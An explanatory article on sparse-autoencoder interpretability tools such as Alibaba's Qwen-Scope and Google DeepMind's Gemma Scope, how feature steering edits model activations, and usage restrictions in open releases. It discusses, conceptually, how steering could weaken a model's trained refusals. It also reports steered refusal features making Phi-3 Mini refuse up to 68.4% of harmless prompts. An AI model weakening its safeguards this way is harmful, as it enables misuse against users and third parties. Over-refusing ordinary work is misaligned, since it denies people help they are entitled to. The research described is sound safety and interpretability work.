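# Interpretability tools that can also edit AI models, and usage restrictions in open model releases

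## What are these tools, and why would a developer restrict their use?

Qwen-Scope is a collection of interpretability tools, meaning software or trained weights that show how an AI model represents and processes information. The Qwen team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba built it for their own language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. On 30 April 2026, the team put it online for anyone to download (GMT8 Press, 2026). It contains 14 sets of sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal state into recognisable parts, for seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 series. The accompanying technical report, *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), proposes four uses: changing a model's output while it runs, checking whether tests for models overlap, sorting and writing training data, and correcting faults during training.

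Only one of the four, checking tests, leaves models unchanged. The others change a model's output or feed into its training. Alibaba Cloud, the company's computing arm, said in its announcement that Qwen-Scope can actively "improve" models as well as interpret them. A tool that can improve a model can presumably also make it worse, or make it do things its developer tried to prevent. Tools that can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes are usually called dual use.

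In a short closing passage on social impact, Deng and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability research does not yet provide sufficient safeguards against misuse. They add no technical safeguard, but they include a written rule against using interpretability tools to interfere with a model's capabilities for purposes other than scientific research, or to make and spread harmful material such as pornographic, violent, discriminatory or incendiary content. Whether such a rule can substitute for the missing safeguard depends partly on what the tool can do.

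### Looking inside a model

Most people use a language model through a company's website or app, where the company can watch for abuse and close accounts. A company that releases an open-weight model gives up that control, because anyone can download, run and modify the weights, which are the numbers, often billions of them, that a model acquires in training. For example, someone can run one of Alibaba's smaller Qwen models on a laptop with the internet switched off, and Alibaba can't monitor what they do with it. Alibaba also can't recall that copy, even though it has since moved on to newer models. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) dates the open release of a Qwen4 model to 4 December.

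A model processes text in stages called layers. When someone types "The capital of France is", the sample sentence in Qwen's instructions for one of the 14 sets, the model computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each word or word fragment at every layer. The model in question, Qwen3.5-27B, has 64 layers, and each activation contains 5,120 numbers.

People can't learn anything from reading such a list. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) recounts that individual units of the network respond to many unrelated things, although researchers had once hoped that each would correspond to one idea. So researchers look for features, which are patterns in the activations that tend to appear with one recognisable concept or behaviour. One feature that the Google DeepMind team found appears to be for idioms. It became active at "socks" in "knock their socks off" and at "nail" in "hit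 the nail on the head".

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, finds features. It learns a large dictionary of them and rewrites any activation as a sum of a few entries, which is why it is called "sparse". In Google DeepMind's example, a model draws on relativity when asked about Einstein and on eggs when writing about omelettes, but has little use for relativity in an omelette recipe. In the Qwen3.5-27B set just mentioned, the dictionary at each layer has 81,920 entries, and the SAE keeps exactly 50 of them at a time. Deng and colleagues trained a separate SAE for every layer of all seven models, at two settings each, for a total of 544 based on the models' layer counts.

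SAEs are trained without a list of concepts to find. People, or a second language model, infer what each feature stands for from the passages where it becomes active, so every label is an interpretation and some will be wrong. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) states that SAEs introduce errors and miss some features, and that the field has no agreed measure of SAE quality.

In steering, a user goes from reading features to editing them, strengthening or weakening a feature while the model runs to change its output. Deng and colleagues prompted a Qwen3 model in English, and it began mixing Chinese into its reply. They ranked the features by strength, found a very active one for Chinese text, and weakened it. The reply was then entirely in English. In a second example, they asked for a continuation of a story in modern Chinese and strengthened a feature for classical Chinese,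 which gave the prose a classical literary style. Neither edit changed the model's weights. Because these two examples were chosen, they show that steering can work but give little evidence of how often it does.

Stray Chinese is a nuisance, but the possibility of someone editing a model's safeguards is a more serious worry. A safeguard is anything meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers create one through refusal training, in which the model learns from many examples of requests and suitable replies. The model should learn to explain how to replace the lock on one's own front door, but refuse to explain how to get through a neighbour's lock unnoticed. This safeguard is stored in the same weights and works through the same activations as everything else the model has learned, so in principle a person who can edit features might edit it too.

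For six of the seven models, Deng and colleagues trained their SAEs on the base version, which has not yet been taught to follow instructions. For the seventh, Qwen3.5-27B, they used an instruction-following version. Qwen advises users that SAEs from a base model are also reasonable for studying its later versions in most situations.

### The documents that come with a release

A model card is a document that a developer publishes alongside a model to describe it, its limits and its intended uses. Developers also publish cards for tools. Qwen's card for the Qwen3.5-27B set gives the number of layers and the size of the dictionary, supplies sample code for reading features, and repeats the technical report's prohibition in a section headed "Caution". It leaves out the report's admission about safeguards, so someone who downloads the tool without reading the report won't see the reason for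 the prohibition.

An acceptable use policy, or AUP, is a developer's list of forbidden or restricted uses. Some developers publish it as a separate document, while the "Caution" section is effectively a very short AUP inside a model card.

A licence is permission from the rights holder to use a work, sometimes with conditions. A permissive licence, such as Apache 2.0, allows use for any purpose if people meet light conditions. According to SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5*, the largest Qwen3.5 model carries that licence. Other licences are more restrictive, often for commercial reasons. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen License Agreement* (2024), which the company attached to an earlier model, lets people use, change and share the material, but a business whose product has more than 100 million monthly users must ask for a separate licence. The agreement has no list of forbidden content. Alibaba still uses both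 approaches. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* describes a free smaller model and a much larger one whose terms change for users who pass a $50 million threshold.

Qwen-Scope also has a licence, separate from the card. The metadata at the top of Qwen's card for another of the sets lists a custom licence, "qwen", and links to its text. A user of the tool therefore has at least two documents to consider, besides those for the underlying model.

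### Why developers publish such tools

Alibaba could have kept Qwen-Scope private because of the worry about misuse, but several developers have released comparable tools. On 19 December 2025, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released a suite for ten of its open Gemma 3 models, covering a base and a chat version at each of the five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the work involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters, and the team believed it was the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI laboratory. A predecessor from July 2024 covered two models with more than 400 SAEs and took about 15% of the computing power Google had used to train the larger model.

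Those figures are one reason to publish the tools, since few university groups could pay for a full suite. Without one, they would have to take a developer's word for what happens inside its models. Google DeepMind says it wants outsiders to be able to audit and debug AI systems and develop defences against hallucinations (confident falsehoods), sycophancy and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to drop its refusals). It also wants researchers to look for cases where the reasoning a model writes out differs from its internal state. Deng and colleagues similarly hope that features might give early signs of deception or hidden objectives that the output alone would not reveal. They present this as future work, and it is the least proven of the benefits.

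Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, encountered a problem similar to the stray Chinese. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a newer reading tool that turns activations into plain sentences, and reports that it helped researchers find the training data responsible. Anthropic published the code, along with a public demonstration on several open models. It had done much the same a year earlier with a method for tracing the steps behind a model's answer. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says it released that method "so that anyone can build on our research".

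The tools also help people study and strengthen safeguards. Deng and colleagues looked for safety-related features that a set of training examples did not activate, then had new examples written to activate them. A model trained on 4,000 ordinary safety examples and 4,000 of the new ones reached 77.75% safety accuracy, compared with 72% when the second 4,000 were safety examples written without targeting those features. Outside researchers also work on the same models; *REINS-SAE*, for example, is a set of SAEs for Qwen3.5 that accompanies a 2026 conference paper on using features to reinforce refusals.

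Developers also have their own reasons to publish these tools. Google DeepMind hoped the first Gemma Scope would make Gemma 2 the best model family for this kind of open research, and every outside paper on a company's models is free research on its product. A developer may also publish a tool without having great faith in the method. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, a forum post, the Google DeepMind team said it had given basic research on SAEs a lower priority but still hoped others would find the suite useful.

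All of these benefits depend on changing a model as well as reading it. Google's *Gemma Scope* page for software developers points visitors to a tutorial where they can view features and modify the model's behaviour. Neuronpedia, the public website that hosts the demonstrations for both Google DeepMind and Anthropic, invites visitors to "explore, visualize, and steer". The research problems on which McDougall and colleagues would like to see progress include detecting and fixing jailbreaks, and helping to find new ones. Finding new jailbreaks is ordinary defensive work, since developers must know about a weakness before they can repair it, but an attacker would also want to know about those weaknesses.

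### Three questions that people run together

Gemma Scope 2 is thus as much a dual-use tool as Qwen-Scope, but McDougall and colleagues released its weights under a Creative Commons licence, CC-BY-4.0, which permits any use with attribution. *Gemma Scope 2*, Google's card for one of the chat models, compares SAEs to a biologist's microscope, explains which files to choose and gives a contact address, but does not list any forbidden uses.

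So whether a tool comes with a ban is poor evidence of how dangerous it is. Experiments are needed to find out what the tool makes possible. Deng and colleagues give one reason for concern when they write of their own training work that "undesirable behaviors are easier to induce than correct ones". But the undesirable behaviour in their case was endless repetition, which is very different from dangerous advice. An experiment would also have to measure the marginal risk, the harm that a release makes possible beyond what people could already do without it. With an open-weight model, they could already do a good deal by retraining it.

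Working out what the terms forbid requires reading the model card, the licence and any usage policy together and checking whether they agree. A ban can cover harmless work or miss harmful work, regardless of what the tool can do.

An open release makes usage restrictions harder to enforce, because Alibaba cannot see what people do with the files on their own machines. People may not need Alibaba's files at all. Kroonen AI's *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* (2026) is an independent SAE for one of the seven models that Qwen-Scope covers. Collecting the data and training it took about four hours. It is far smaller than Alibaba's suite, but it is licensed under Apache 2.0, and people can download it without opening a Qwen-Scope card.

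## How can a tool for reading a model also change it?

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation into a list of feature strengths, and people use this half to read a model. The decoder turns the list back into an activation. Developers need the decoder during training to check how much information the encoder has lost, but it also stores the pattern of numbers that represents each feature inside the model. Anyone who has that pattern can change the model's behavior by adding it to an activation while the model runs. Qwen's sample code for reading features loads only the encoder, from a file that also contains the decoder.

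### From an activation to features and back

Qwen-Scope uses the TopK SAE design, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues applied to OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). For one layer of Qwen3.5-27B, the SAE starts with an activation, h, of 5,120 numbers. Its encoder has a row of 5,120 numbers for each of 81,920 features. To score a feature, the encoder multiplies each number in the activation by the matching number in the feature's row, then sums the results and adds a fixed correction for that feature. The score is high when the activation resembles the row.

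The SAE then keeps the 50 highest scores and sets the other 81,870 to zero. The scores it keeps are the feature strengths that a researcher sees. This design is called TopK because it keeps only the top k scores, with k set to 50 here. The Qwen team also trained a second set of SAEs for the same model with k set to 100.

The decoder holds a column of 5,120 numbers for each feature. It multiplies the column of each surviving feature by that feature's score, adds the 50 results together, and adds a correction of its own. The outcome, ĥ, is a reconstruction of the original activation. In symbols:

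a = TopK(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec a + b_dec

Here W_enc is the encoder's grid of rows, W_dec is the decoder's grid of columns, the two b terms are the corrections, and a is the list of feature strengths.

Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce the squared difference between h and ĥ over a very large amount of text. The SAE can use only 50 columns for each activation, so its columns must capture recurring patterns to keep that difference small.

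Earlier SAEs kept the list short by penalising the total of the scores, which also shrank every score towards zero. Keeping only the top k scores avoids this shrinkage. In large dictionaries, many features also go dead, meaning they stop activating altogether. Gao and colleagues found that as many as 90% of features died without countermeasures, compared with only 7% in their largest SAE, which had 16 million features and used countermeasures. The Qwen team adopted one of these countermeasures and reports a negligible number of dead features in almost all of its SAEs.

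Each layer's SAE for Qwen3.5-27B contains about 839 million numbers, so the 64 SAEs in one set contain nearly 54 billion, about twice as many as the model itself.

Even so, an SAE's reconstruction misses a good deal of what the model uses. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with reconstructions from their largest SAE, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% as much computing power.

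### Adding a direction to an activation

A decoder column and an activation both contain 5,120 numbers, so researchers can add the column to the activation number by number. They call each column a direction because adding it moves the activation in a particular direction through the space of possible activations. Google DeepMind fixed every column's length at 1 when training Gemma Scope 2, so that a feature's score alone gives its strength.

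*Qwen-Scope* gives the usual formula for steering:

h′ = h + αd

The original activation is h, the feature's direction is d, and α is a number the user chooses. A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α weakens it. The model then uses the edited activation, h′, in place of h in its remaining layers.

A made-up example with two numbers instead of 5,120 shows the arithmetic. Suppose the activation is h = (2, 1) and the direction for French text is d = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The strength of the French feature is the sum of the products of matching numbers, which is (2 × 0.6) + (1 × 0.8) = 2.

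| Edit | Activation | Strength of the French feature |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0 |
| Subtract 2.0d | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0 |
| Add 3d | (3.8, 3.4) | 3.8 × 0.6 + 3.4 × 0.8 = 5.0 |

Subtracting twice the direction removes the feature completely, and adding three times the direction raises its strength by exactly three.

Real edits are messier, mainly because features overlap. Suppose the toy model also has a feature for formal writing, with the direction (1, 0) and a starting strength of 2. Adding French raises that strength to 3.8, and removing French instead lowers it to 0.8, although nobody meant to change it. Editing one feature leaves another unchanged only if their directions are at right angles. A space of 5,120 numbers has room for at most 5,120 directions that are all at right angles to each other, but Qwen's dictionary has 81,920 directions,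 so some of them must overlap.

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, tested whether this crowding predicts how hard a feature is to steer. They found that it partly does, with correlations of up to about 0.55 in magnitude between how close a feature was to its neighbours and how large a push it needed. In Qwen3-8B, crowding helped predict whether a feature would respond at all, but not how large a push the responsive features would need.

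The toy example also uses the same direction for reading and writing. In Gemma Scope 2, each feature's encoder row and decoder column start out identical but can diverge during training, so adding 3d may not raise the encoder's reading by exactly 3. A TopK SAE keeps only the highest scores, so a weakly active feature can read as zero.

The right size for a push depends on the length of the activations it is added to. In *VERS*, a study of how to shorten a model's reasoning, Vitenko (2026) found that activations at one layer of Qwen3-1.7B have an average length of about 900, so a push of 3 would have little effect there. Vitenko therefore set the push as a fraction of the activation's length, so that a setting of 1 adds a vector as long as the activation.

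The SAE's reconstruction errors matter more for some edits than for others. The formula above adds a direction to the original activation, so it keeps whatever the SAE missed. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) instead changed one score in the feature list, ran the list through the decoder and replaced the activation with the result, which discards whatever the SAE failed to capture.

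### Finding a feature worth changing

One set of SAEs for Qwen3.5-27B contains more than five million features across the model's 64 layers, and a user who wants to change the model's language has to find the right one. The most direct way is to collect some text that has the property and some that doesn't, run both through the encoder, and look for the features whose average strength differs most. For a language, a feature's score is its average strength on text in that language minus its average on text in the others. A feature that averages 9 on Chinese and 0.5 on other languages would score 8.5, while one that averages 20 on every language would score zero.

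The alternative is to search the labels that a language model has written for the features. This works for millions of features at once, but the labels can be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a case from earlier research in which a feature became active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a description that covered every use of "stop" received a high score. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that researchers judge a label by how well it predicts when the feature will be active. A feature can pass this test and still be useless for changing the model.

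Arad and colleagues demonstrated this with Google's Gemma 2 models. One feature in an early layer responded reliably to the word "primary". When they strengthened it a little, nothing happened, and when they strengthened it a lot, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". By contrast, a feature in a later layer had activity that did not match the words it promoted, but when they strengthened it by the right amount, the model wrote fluently about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. When they strengthened it too much, the model wrote "hair hair hair".

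Among thousands of randomly chosen features, few were good at both detecting input and influencing output. Features in early layers mostly detected words in the input, while those in the last third of the model mostly influenced the output. Someone who picks a feature because it activates on the right text may therefore pick one that has no effect on the output.

Choosing features by their effect on output greatly improved SAE steering on AxBench, a benchmark that compares ways of steering a model towards a concept. At one layer of a Gemma 2 chat model, SAE steering scored 0.191 in the original AxBench study. Arad and colleagues raised this to 0.546 by discarding features with little influence on the output. That is close to the 0.602 scored by LoRA, a form of retraining that needs relatively little compute. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) also came close to the LoRA result,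 using labelled examples to select and name the features.

Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 1.075, about twice the best of these SAE results. So for anything a model will do on request, prompting is easier and more effective. Feature editing is more useful for things a model does without being asked, such as lapsing into Chinese, and for things it won't do when asked.

A user also has to choose how strong to make an edit. Goodfire, an interpretability company, asked Llama 3.3 70B about the Andromeda Galaxy while strengthening a feature for pirate speech. According to Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, a few pirate phrases appeared at a setting of 0.4, and the style changed completely at around 0.5. At 0.6, the model still got most facts right, but not the galaxy's size. At 1, many facts were wrong, and some figures were given in knots. At 1.4, every factual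 claim was wrong, but the language model Goodfire used as a judge still scored the answer highly because it was instructed to assess only coherence and pirate style.

### Steering experiments with Qwen models

The Qwen team's steering examples, involving stray Chinese and a classical Chinese style, were single cases, but a separate experiment provides better evidence on stray Chinese. In *SASFT*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), most of them at Alibaba, studied five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families. They collected replies that had switched into Chinese without reason and measured the Chinese feature at each word or word fragment. In all five models, the feature's score rose gradually before the switch. *Qwen-Scope* repeats their analysis.

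They then subtracted the Chinese direction from the final layer at the point just before the switch. The more they subtracted, the fewer replies switched. Subtracting the English direction had little effect, so the improvement did not come from disturbing the activation in general. But the researchers already knew where each switch would happen, which a company running a chatbot would not know.

The team's experiments went in both directions on endless repetition, a rare fault in which a model keeps writing the same passage until something stops it. To find the responsible features, the team compared the same word at its first appearance and its last repetition, and looked for the features that had grown most. Using the same word ensured that the difference had to do with repetition rather than the word itself.

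Strengthening these features made normal replies repetitive, and weakening them reduced repetition in replies prone to it. *Qwen-Scope* therefore provides evidence that the features help cause repetition, as well as accompanying it. The same feature can improve a reply or make it worse, depending on the sign of α.

The features also had a legitimate use. They were highly active when a user asked the model to repeat a question and when the model copied out the options in a multiple-choice test. Permanently suppressing them to fix the fault might also stop the model from quoting.

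### Making the edit permanent

Steering works only while someone keeps changing the activations, but Deng, Wan and colleagues wanted a model that stayed in one language by itself. They also wanted to avoid large edits, which can harm the model's other abilities. A language's features exist in several layers, so an edit at the final layer has to be large to make up for the untouched earlier ones.

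Their method, SASFT, is a change to fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on example replies. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards the model for predicting the next word of the example. It gives no specific signal against switching language. SASFT adds a penalty for that:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × feature penalty

The loss is the number that training tries to make as small as possible, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. To discourage Chinese, the training program measures the Chinese features while the model processes text in other languages. It compares their scores with their average for that language and adds any excess to the penalty. If the average for Thai text were −1, for example, a score of 2 would add 3 to the penalty, and a score of −2 would add nothing. The program applies no penalty on Chinese text, because the model should still be able to write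 Chinese.

The scores are taken before the TopK step, or its equivalent in other SAEs, so they can be negative. This is also why the averages matter. A simpler version that used zero as the threshold for every language worked less well in most tests.

Deng, Wan and colleagues tested the method on the five models with three unwanted languages (Chinese, Russian and Korean) and two sizes of training set, for 30 combinations. They compared it with ordinary fine-tuning and with two other remedies. One added reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies and a program rewards it for staying in the right language. The other made words in the unwanted language less probable during fine-tuning, without using features.

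With the larger training set, Qwen3-1.7B still put stray Chinese into 0.81% of its replies after ordinary fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning reduced this to 0.66%, the penalty on words to 0.53%, and SASFT to 0.22%. Stray Korean fell from 0.36% to zero. Stray Chinese fell less in the larger Qwen3-8B, from 0.96% to 0.66%.

SASFT cut the rate by more than half in 23 of the 30 combinations. In the paper's results table, it beat the alternatives in all but two cases, although *SASFT* describes it as better in every case. Reinforcement learning reduced stray Korean more in Llama 3.1 8B with the larger training set, and stray Russian more in Qwen3-8B with the smaller one. But it was also erratic, and in one case more than doubled the amount of stray Korean. Scores on general benchmarks mostly changed little under SASFT.

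For the Gemma and Llama models, Deng, Wan and colleagues used SAEs that other teams had published. So people at one company retrained two other companies' models using public interpretability tools. Nobody needs the SAE after training, because the change is in the weights. Anyone who gets a copy of the retrained model also gets the change, even if they have never heard of the tool.

### Why bad behaviour is easier to produce

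The Qwen team could not use the same penalty for endless repetition, since it might have interfered with harmless repetition. They used reinforcement learning instead. But a model learns from the replies it writes during training, and it rarely gets stuck in a loop, so it has few chances to learn to avoid loops.

The team solved this by deliberately causing the missing failures. The model wrote a group of replies to each question, all but the last of them normally. For the last reply, the team strengthened the repetition features to make the model likely to repeat itself. The training program then scored the group and adjusted the model towards the better replies and away from the worse ones.

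The team tried this on three Qwen3 models, the largest with 30 billion parameters, and counted repetitive replies to about 10,000 separate prompts during training. The rate fell sharply early on and became very low in all three. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with the same setup but no steered replies, reduced it only modestly. Effects on general benchmarks were mixed.

The team first hoped to use steering for the opposite purpose, to produce especially good replies for the model to imitate. They gave this up because steering alone could not produce correct answers to problems that need several precise steps of reasoning, and because it could make the text less fluent. This experience led them to observe that undesirable behaviour is easier to induce than correct behaviour.

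The formula suggests a reason. Steering pushes the model in the same direction at every word. This constant push is well suited to making a model repeat itself in a loop, but it can't supply the different action needed at each step of solving an equation. Clumsiness also matters less in a bad example, which can still serve its purpose, than in a good one, which would teach the model to be clumsy.

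Dual use is a concern here because a person can degrade a model by breaking only one thing, whereas improving it requires leaving everything else intact. Both of the Qwen team's training methods also depend on a person to choose which features to discourage and which replies to reward, and the methods work the same way whatever that person's reasons are.

But the evidence for this observation is limited to work on repetition and an abandoned attempt for which *Qwen-Scope* gives no figures. The observation also covers only some kinds of misuse. Working instructions for something dangerous have to be correct through many steps, like the solution to an equation, so steering is unlikely to supply them to a model that lacks the knowledge. However, if a model already has the knowledge and only a trained habit of refusing holds it back, steering may only need to weaken that habit, without supplying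 any correct steps. Experiments would be needed to show whether refusals are as easy to disturb as the Qwen team found repetition to be.

### Tools that read and tools that write

SAEs are one of several kinds of tool for looking inside models, and some kinds make it easier than others to go from reading a model to editing it.

| Tool | What it tells the user | How a user can edit with it |
|---|---|---|
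| Probe | Whether an activation has one chosen property | It has no editing function, but its direction may help with steering |
| Sparse autoencoder | Which features in a large dictionary are active | Add or subtract a feature's direction |
| Transcoder | Which features explain one processing step inside a layer | Add or subtract a feature's direction in the step's output |
| Natural language autoencoder | What an activation represents, in sentences | Rewrite the sentences and turn them back into an activation |
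| Knowledge editing | Where the model stores a fact, in many methods | Overwrite the weights that store it |

Knowledge editing comes closest to only changing a model, without reading it. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) gives the example of the fact that Rome is in Italy. To make a model place Rome in another country, an editor would look for a small change to the weights that works however a user phrases the question and doesn't affect the model's other knowledge or its general quality.

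One well-known method, ROME, treats part of a layer as a lookup table in which looking up a subject returns a fact. It finds the relevant entry and then rewrites it, so the edit depends on some reading of the model. A successor, MEMIT, can insert thousands of facts at once. According to *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026), neither method has an explicit mechanism to protect the other facts in the same weights. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that any change to the weights will inevitably affect other knowledge. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites a test in which edits that worked on the original prompt became less reliable when people asked natural questions or let the model answer freely.

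A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts a processing step's output from the step's input instead of rebuilding the activation it receives. Researchers can use it to trace how features in one layer lead to features in another. Like an SAE, it has a decoder with a column for each feature, and each column is a direction that can be added to the model's activations.

Editing looks most like ordinary writing with natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). One model describes an activation in sentences, and a second turns the sentences back into an activation. In an example from Anthropic, the description showed that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit" before it had written the line. To change the plan,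 a researcher replaces "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, converts both versions into activations, and adds the difference between them to the original activation. This uses the same steering formula as before, with a direction that comes from a text edit.

Vitenko built a small tool of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B and used it to make the model second-guess itself less. At 35 points in a single solution where the model was about to express doubt, Vitenko rewrote the description so that it predicted the next step of the solution, then averaged the resulting differences into one direction. Adding that direction at paragraph breaks shortened the model's answers to a standard set of school maths problems by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On hard competition problems, however, the edit made the model switch into Chinese in 37% of its attempts, which is the fault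 Alibaba's researchers were trying to fix.

The direction also shortened the reasoning of Qwen3 models larger than the model it came from, with up to 235 billion parameters. It was applied with a conversion fitted to each larger model and a separately tuned strength. So a tool isn't strictly limited to changing models of the size it was built for.

Probes are the best candidates for tools that only read. A probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled activations to recognise one property, such as the language of a text. It has no decoder, and reading a property accurately does not necessarily make it useful for control. Vitenko trained a probe that could predict fairly well whether the model was about to check its work usefully. Two attempts to steer more selectively, preserving the useful checks, still failed to improve the balance between length and accuracy.

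Yet a simple probe also learns the direction along which the property varies, which can help with editing. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that SAE features pointing in much the same direction as a probe tend to steer about equally well, and that choosing features only by their statistical scores misses some of them. Steering doesn't require a trained tool. To get a direction to compare with the one from the text edits, Vitenko took the average activation just before an ordinary paragraph and subtracted the average just before the model wrote "Wait" in 297 correct solutions.

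## Can editing features make a model more or less capable?

Editing a feature could change a model's abilities in four ways. It could damage an ability, as happened when the Qwen team strengthened repetition features and normal replies turned into loops. It could stop the model from using knowledge it has learned. It could draw out an ability the model has but rarely uses, or add one it never had.

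Editing features can easily damage a model's capabilities, and there is some evidence that it can suppress specific knowledge. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak et al., 2024) cites an experiment by Farrell, Lau and Conmy in which steering suppressed a model's knowledge of biology. But steering doesn't change the weights, so the knowledge returns when the steering stops.

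Adding an ability is much harder. An SAE learns its directions from the model's own activations, so its dictionary contains only patterns that the model already produces. Even a useful pattern does nothing if the rest of the model doesn't respond to it. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a direction for backtracking, the habit of noticing a mistake and going back, taken from a base model's activations. In a version of the model trained to reason, this direction induced backtracking about as well as one taken from the reasoning model itself, but neither direction made the base model backtrack.

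The timing of an edit also matters. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) tests whether a reasoning model has mainly learned when to use skills that the base model already has. It uses a hybrid in which a base model writes the text and a classifier taken from a reasoning model determines when to add each direction. If the hypothesis is right, constantly pushing in one direction leaves out much of what makes reasoning work.

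The steering formula allows for more than this. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained the direction instead of reading it from the model, and at many layers a single trained direction recovered a substantial part of the gain from full fine-tuning. But that improvement comes from training, which doesn't require an SAE.

### What stronger refusals cost Phi-3 Mini

The clearest measurements of damage come from an attempt by O'Brien and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, to make the company's small Phi-3 Mini model refuse harmful requests more often. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the model's sixth layer and looked at which features were active while the model refused one plainly dangerous request. Fewer than 100 were active on more than one word fragment. They strengthened candidates from this group and counted refusals on 250 test prompts. One feature had the strongest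 and most consistent effect, so they fixed its strength at 10 or 12 while the model wrote its replies.

They then ran three ordinary benchmarks: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects; TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions; and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. For comparison, they gave the unsteered model a written instruction to consider safety before replying.

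| Measure | Unsteered | Written instruction | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Jailbreaks over several turns that succeeded | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| Harmless prompts refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| MMLU | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 65.0% | 67.2% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

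Steering made the model much harder to misuse, but at the higher setting it also refused two-thirds of harmless prompts and solved fewer than half as many maths problems. Its MMLU score was not far above the 25% that guessing would give.

The steered model lost points because it gave wrong answers. The team found no refusals in its benchmark answers, and on MMLU the model strongly favored option C. The SAE's reconstruction errors can't explain the losses either, because the team added back whatever the SAE had missed.

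O'Brien and colleagues found that strengthening a feature for Western philosophy could lower accuracy even more than strengthening the refusal feature. One reply credited the computer scientist Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. In Llama 3.1 8B, strengthening a refusal feature raised refusals of harmful prompts from 59.8% to 80.0% but lowered the MMLU score from 68.0% to 59.1%.

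These results come from small SAEs and from steering applied to every prompt, including harmless ones. The team suggested steering only when a separate classifier is unsure about a prompt, which would leave most ordinary requests unaffected.

### Later attempts to reduce the cost

Researchers have since confirmed that steering can reduce a model's general ability and found ways to limit the loss. In tests on Qwen and Gemma models, *AbsTopK* (2025) reports that conventional SAE steering improved safety but lowered MMLU scores. It proposes an SAE designed for features that work in both directions, which made the models much safer while preserving more of their general ability.

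*CorrSteer* (2025) instead has users choose features based on what is active while the model writes its answer, rather than while it reads the prompt. The paper introduces a "Side Effect Ratio" to measure unintended damage, which was lower for its method than for fine-tuning at similar accuracy. Fine-tuning has side effects too, so a developer can't avoid them just by using it instead of steering.

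It is difficult to use an SAE's published quality scores to predict how much an edit will damage the model. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) compared 13 Gemma Scope SAEs for the same layer. Neither the number of active features nor the reconstruction error reliably predicted how well steering would balance safety against usefulness, so a user has to make the edit and then test the model.

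Stronger edits generally do more harm. In the paper that introduced the *AxBench* steering benchmark, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that every steering method they tested made a model worse at following instructions as the steering got stronger. Jørgensen and Hansen defend SAEs as steering tools, but they still describe steering as "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in production for that reason.

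### Side effects in Qwen's own experiments

The Qwen team used features to guide training, so any side effects stay in the weights. *Qwen-Scope* gives benchmark results for SASFT, the fine-tuning method that discourages stray Chinese, and for the reinforcement learning (RL) that used steered replies as bad examples. The table shows changes in percentage points, relative to ordinary fine-tuning for SASFT and to the same model before RL for RL.

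| Benchmark | SASFT, 1.7B | SASFT, 8B | RL, 1.7B | RL, 8B | RL, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | +0.91 | −2.06 | −0.10 | 0.00 | +0.48 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a likely continuation) | +0.18 | −2.88 | +1.26 | +0.95 | −0.95 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.00 | +0.50 | +0.25 | −0.88 | +0.63 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | −0.05 | +0.27 | −1.88 | −2.08 | −0.73 |
| MGSM (school maths in several languages) | −2.06 | +0.42 | +5.56 | +2.28 | +5.84 |

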